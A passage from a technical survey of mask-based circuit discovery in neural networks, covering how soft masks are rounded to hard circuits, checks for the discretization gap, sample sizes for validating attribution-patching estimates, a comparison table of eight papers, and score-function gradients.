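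Another test is to vary the size penalty. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* found that performance held steady up to a penalty weight of 0.975 in GPT-2 and about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then dropped sharply. Each penalty weight needs a new training run. The test also can't show whether the rounding rule is bad, because all the circuits share the same rule.

Researchers can also lower the temperature after training, which moves the masks toward 0 or 1 in small steps. For masks of the form sigmoid(z/τ), three masks of 0.4 at τ = 1 become 0.31 at τ = 0.5 and 0.017 at τ = 0.1. The error rises from 0 to 0.08 and then to 1.32, which shows how much hardening the solution tolerates. Retraining at several temperatures instead tests whether a different run would produce masks that round better. This requires a full run per temperature, and very low temperatures can make training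 unstable, as Kim found with logic gates.

### Following one choice from 0 to 1

To examine a single edge, the researcher fixes all other masks at 0 or 1, moves this edge's mask from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and plots the metric, which takes 11 evaluations. A gradient estimate for the edge is reliable if the plot is a straight line, but may not be if it curves. A dip or peak in the middle means that training could exploit an intermediate mask value that no hard circuit has, as with the component that outputs x².

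For a soft prompt, the same plot follows one vector along the line to its nearest token and shows where the attack stops working. Nobody can plot millions of edges, so it makes sense to plot those closest to the threshold, those with the largest estimated effects, and a few chosen at random. The plots miss interactions between components. In an OR gate, for example, each component's plot would be flat as long as the other component stays on.

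Gao and colleagues tried to force every node in their circuits to take one of two activation values by gradually turning a smooth function into a step. This often worked, although the results were noisy. But one node in a circuit for closing brackets has three meaningful values (outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list), so any rounding to two values would merge two of them.

### Looking beyond the target metric

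A developer who removes parts of a model that people will keep using needs to test its general abilities before and after, because an attack success rate of zero can come from a broken model, as in SafeSeek's soft run. This testing takes a few benchmark runs, but it misses damage to any ability the benchmarks don't cover.

Such damage may not show up in accuracy. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) pruned half the weights of an image classifier, using a training objective with a term that makes the soft and hard versions agree. Without this term, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.72% to 83.37%, but certified robustness fell from 74% to 67%. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which the classifier's answer almost certainly stays right when, for example, a face starts to smile. The robustness test used 100 images,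 so the drop of seven images could partly be chance.

An isolated circuit only has to perform one task, so general benchmarks don't suit it. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is a wider check than task accuracy, but Yu and colleagues prefer task accuracy. They object in the DiscoGP paper that KL divergence penalizes a circuit for losing unrelated abilities. The same run produces both numbers, so there is little reason to report only one.

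Bhaskar and colleagues also checked their circuits against the full model by removing each circuit edge from the circuit and, separately, from the model, then comparing the effects. On all four tasks, edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, though some edges had a small effect only in the circuit. The check takes two evaluations per edge, or about 2,100 for the 1,041-edge CodeLlama circuit.

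### Building a rival of the same size

To find out whether the search settled on a poor hard solution, a researcher must compare it with another hard solution of equal size. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with an image classifier in *S2HPruner*. They used masks to cut the classifier's computation to 15%, then retrained the smaller network from scratch. It reached 77.65% accuracy, while three randomly pruned networks reached between 76.46% and 76.96%. The learned choice added only about one point, and retraining accounted for the rest of the accuracy.

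Circuits are not retrained, so a random set of edges will usually fail and is too easy a baseline to beat. A greedy selection of the edges with the largest gradient scores is a harder one. Gao and colleagues instead compared circuit sizes at equal loss, and their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than gradient scores did at every target loss.

A local search takes less work than building a new circuit. The researcher adds, removes or swaps single edges in the rounded solution and checks whether the score improves. In the three-edge example, masks of 1, 0 and 0 have a gap of 0 and an error of 0.04, but adding a second edge reduces the error to 0. A local search can miss improvements that require several changes at once.

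Repeating a training run shows how much the resulting circuits normally vary. In Bhaskar and colleagues' 12 runs per task, two circuits typically shared 50% to 70% of their combined edges. Finding a circuit with different edges therefore doesn't mean the method failed, unless that circuit also scores better. Each run on GPT-2 takes 45 minutes, so 12 runs take about nine hours. When soft prompts are used to test what a model knows, the equivalent control is to run the same attack on a model that never saw the data.

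### Checking sixty gradient estimates

For attribution patching, the test is to make some of the replacements. Suppose a researcher draws 60 components at random, patches each one exactly, and finds that none of the estimates has the wrong sign. If a share p of all estimates had the wrong sign, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰

At p = 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. An error rate of 5% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the limit at 95% confidence:

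p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. Getting the limit below 1% requires 299 components with no errors. One wrong sign among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that every component in the sample has a meaningful sign, but many components have almost no effect, and their signs are noise. If the researcher sets a minimum effect in advance and only 12 of the 60 exceed it, a clean result limits the error rate among such components to 22%, not 4.9%. An estimate can also have the right sign but the wrong size, so the sizes need checking as well. In the sigmoid example, the estimate of −0.141 for a true change of −0.964 would pass the sign test.

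Rare but important components need a separate sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components account for most of a behavior, and only their estimates have the wrong sign. The overall error rate is 1%, so an upper limit of 4.9% would be correct even though the estimates are wrong for the components that matter most. A random sample of 60 would miss all ten about 54% of the time.

The second sample should include all components with large estimates and all those flagged by a warning such as Zhang and Wang's reliability score. It will still miss important components that have small estimates and aren't flagged, which is why Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components. The researcher should report the two samples' error rates separately, because the formula holds only for the random sample.

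### What eight papers report

The table covers eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that learn masks over transformers, mostly language models. Six are the sources of the main mask methods discussed so far. The other two, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* and *S^3martCirc* (2026), came from a search for descriptions of rounding rules. These eight papers can't be used to estimate a rate for the field, partly because the search favored papers that describe their rounding.

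| Paper | Score before rounding | Score after rounding | Rounding rule | Threshold sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | No | Yes | Share of edges kept equals the average mask | No, varies the target size |
| Li and Janson | No | Yes | Threshold on each edge's parameter | Partial, adds undecided edges |
| Yu and colleagues, DiscoGP | Masks already binary | Yes | 0.5 for each random draw | None in the main text |
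| Gao and colleagues | Masks already binary | Yes | Number of nodes that reaches a target loss | No, varies the target loss |
| *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* | No | Yes | Fixed formula | No, varies the size penalty |
| Yu and colleagues, SafeSeek | Masks already binary | Yes | Fixed threshold, such as 0.5 | Not audited |
| *S^3martCirc* | Not audited | Yes | Keep if important outweighs unimportant | Not audited |
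| *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms* | Not audited | Not audited | Smallest threshold that removes about 98% of edges | Not audited |

Readers can judge the hard circuits from their scores after rounding. But the three papers marked "No" in the first column don't give the number needed to calculate the discretization gap. Three other papers have no soft masks to score in the forward pass. For Gao and colleagues, the closest equivalent would be comparing the circuit from the last training step with the one they select afterwards.

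The rules can give different results for the same mask. The lenient formula in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* keeps a node with a mask value of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 removes it, and a threshold that depends on the other masks may do either. In *S^3martCirc*, each node has three coefficients that add up to 1, for being unimportant, passing information through, or performing its own computation. The method keeps a node if the sum of the last two exceeds the first. With coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it keeps the node, although a rule that picked the largest coefficient would remove it.

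### Training soft and hard versions to agree

Testing finds a gap only after training. Lin and colleagues try to prevent it by running the soft and the rounded network at every training step. Leaving out weighting factors, they minimize

task loss of the soft network + penalty for missing the target size + difference between soft and hard outputs

The last term can separate solutions that otherwise tie. In the three-edge example, the squared difference between the soft and hard outputs is 1.44 for three masks of 0.4, 0.04 for masks of 1, 0.2 and 0, and 0 for masks of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Three masks of 0 also give a difference of 0, so the task loss is still needed to rule them out.

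Lin and colleagues compared this joint training with a two-stage version on CIFAR-100. The two-stage version trained only the soft network at first, then added the agreement term during fine-tuning:

| Training | Soft accuracy | Hard accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft first, then 10 epochs together | 79.91% | 76.42% | 3.49 |
| Soft first, then 100 epochs together | 80.14% | 79.07% | 1.07 |
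| Soft first, then 250 epochs together | 79.82% | 79.49% | 0.33 |
| Soft first, then 500 epochs together | 79.31% | 79.46% | −0.15 |
| Together from the start | 80.14% | 79.77% | 0.37 |

The hard network's score is a better target than the gap. Between 100 and 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the gap shrank by 1.22 points, but 0.83 of those points came from the soft network getting worse. Joint training from the start produced the best hard network, even though its gap was slightly larger than in two of the other runs.

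Accuracy after rounding depends heavily on where the gradients flow. The two networks share their weights, and Lin and colleagues let the disagreement between the networks update those weights only through the hard network, which gave 79.77% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 65.55% when the disagreement could also update the weights through the soft network, and to 3.95% when the weights received no gradient from the hard network. Stopping the disagreement from updating the masks lowered accuracy only to 78.30%.

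Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting the weights, which a circuit researcher can't do without changing the model under study. Only the smaller benefit, from better masks, could carry over to circuit discovery. He and Chen's method is closer to circuit discovery because it freezes the weights while it searches for masks. It also adds random noise to the masks and penalizes predictions that change with the noise, so that nearby masks give similar results. But He and Chen fine-tune the weights after rounding. Both studies used image classifiers, so the benefit for circuits in language models is untested. Each training step would also need an extra run of the model with rounded masks.

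### Gradients that need no relaxation

Score-function gradients avoid values between 0 and 1 altogether. The researcher gives each edge a probability of being in the circuit, draws complete circuits, and makes the edges in good circuits more likely. The calculation is

slope of the average loss = average of L(m) · (slope of log p(m))

where m is a drawn circuit, L(m) its loss, and p(m) the probability of drawing it. Only the probability needs a slope, so the model runs nothing but hard circuits.

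In the three-edge example, suppose one edge is kept, one is removed, and the third is included with probability 0.5. The loss is 0 with the third edge and 0.04 without it. The slope of the draw's log-probability with respect to the inclusion probability is 2 when the edge is included and −2 when it isn't. Multiplying loss by slope gives 0 and −0.08, which average to −0.04, exactly the change in loss from adding the edge. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling estimates the same quantity with partly open edges.

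This method's estimates are noisy. Adding 1 to every loss doesn't change which circuit is better, but it changes the two contributions to 2 and −2.08. Their average is still −0.04, but each draw is about 50 times as large as that in magnitude. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, half the effect, would take about 10,000 draws. Subtracting a baseline of 1.02 from the loss solves the problem here, because both contributions are then −0.04. In a model with thousands of edges, the loss also varies with all the other random choices, and a constant baseline can't remove that variation.

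The method is more attractive where a relaxation makes little sense. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer and draws each token at random, so ordinary gradients can't pass from the answer back through the text. A circuit search could use the probabilities of the drawn tokens instead:

slope for mask z = average of D(x) · Σₜ (slope of log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

Here x is a complete text generated by the masked model, xₜ is its token at position t, and D(x) is its score, for example 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Averaging these slopes over several values of z between 0 and 1 would give each component a score, as EAP-IG does for a single output. Although the tokens stay discrete, the masks are still relaxed, so the final circuit needs the same tests as any other.

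This combination is a proposal with no experimental results. Noise could be a serious obstacle, because the sum has one term for every token. If all tokens contribute equally, the sum for a 1,000-token text is about 32 times as noisy as a single term. A small change early in the text can also lead to a different continuation.

A direct check is to sample texts with a component switched on, sample more with it switched off, and compare the share of right answers. If the model is right about half the time, it takes roughly 800 texts in each condition to distinguish a change of 5 percentage points from chance. That is too many to repeat for every component but feasible for a shortlist.
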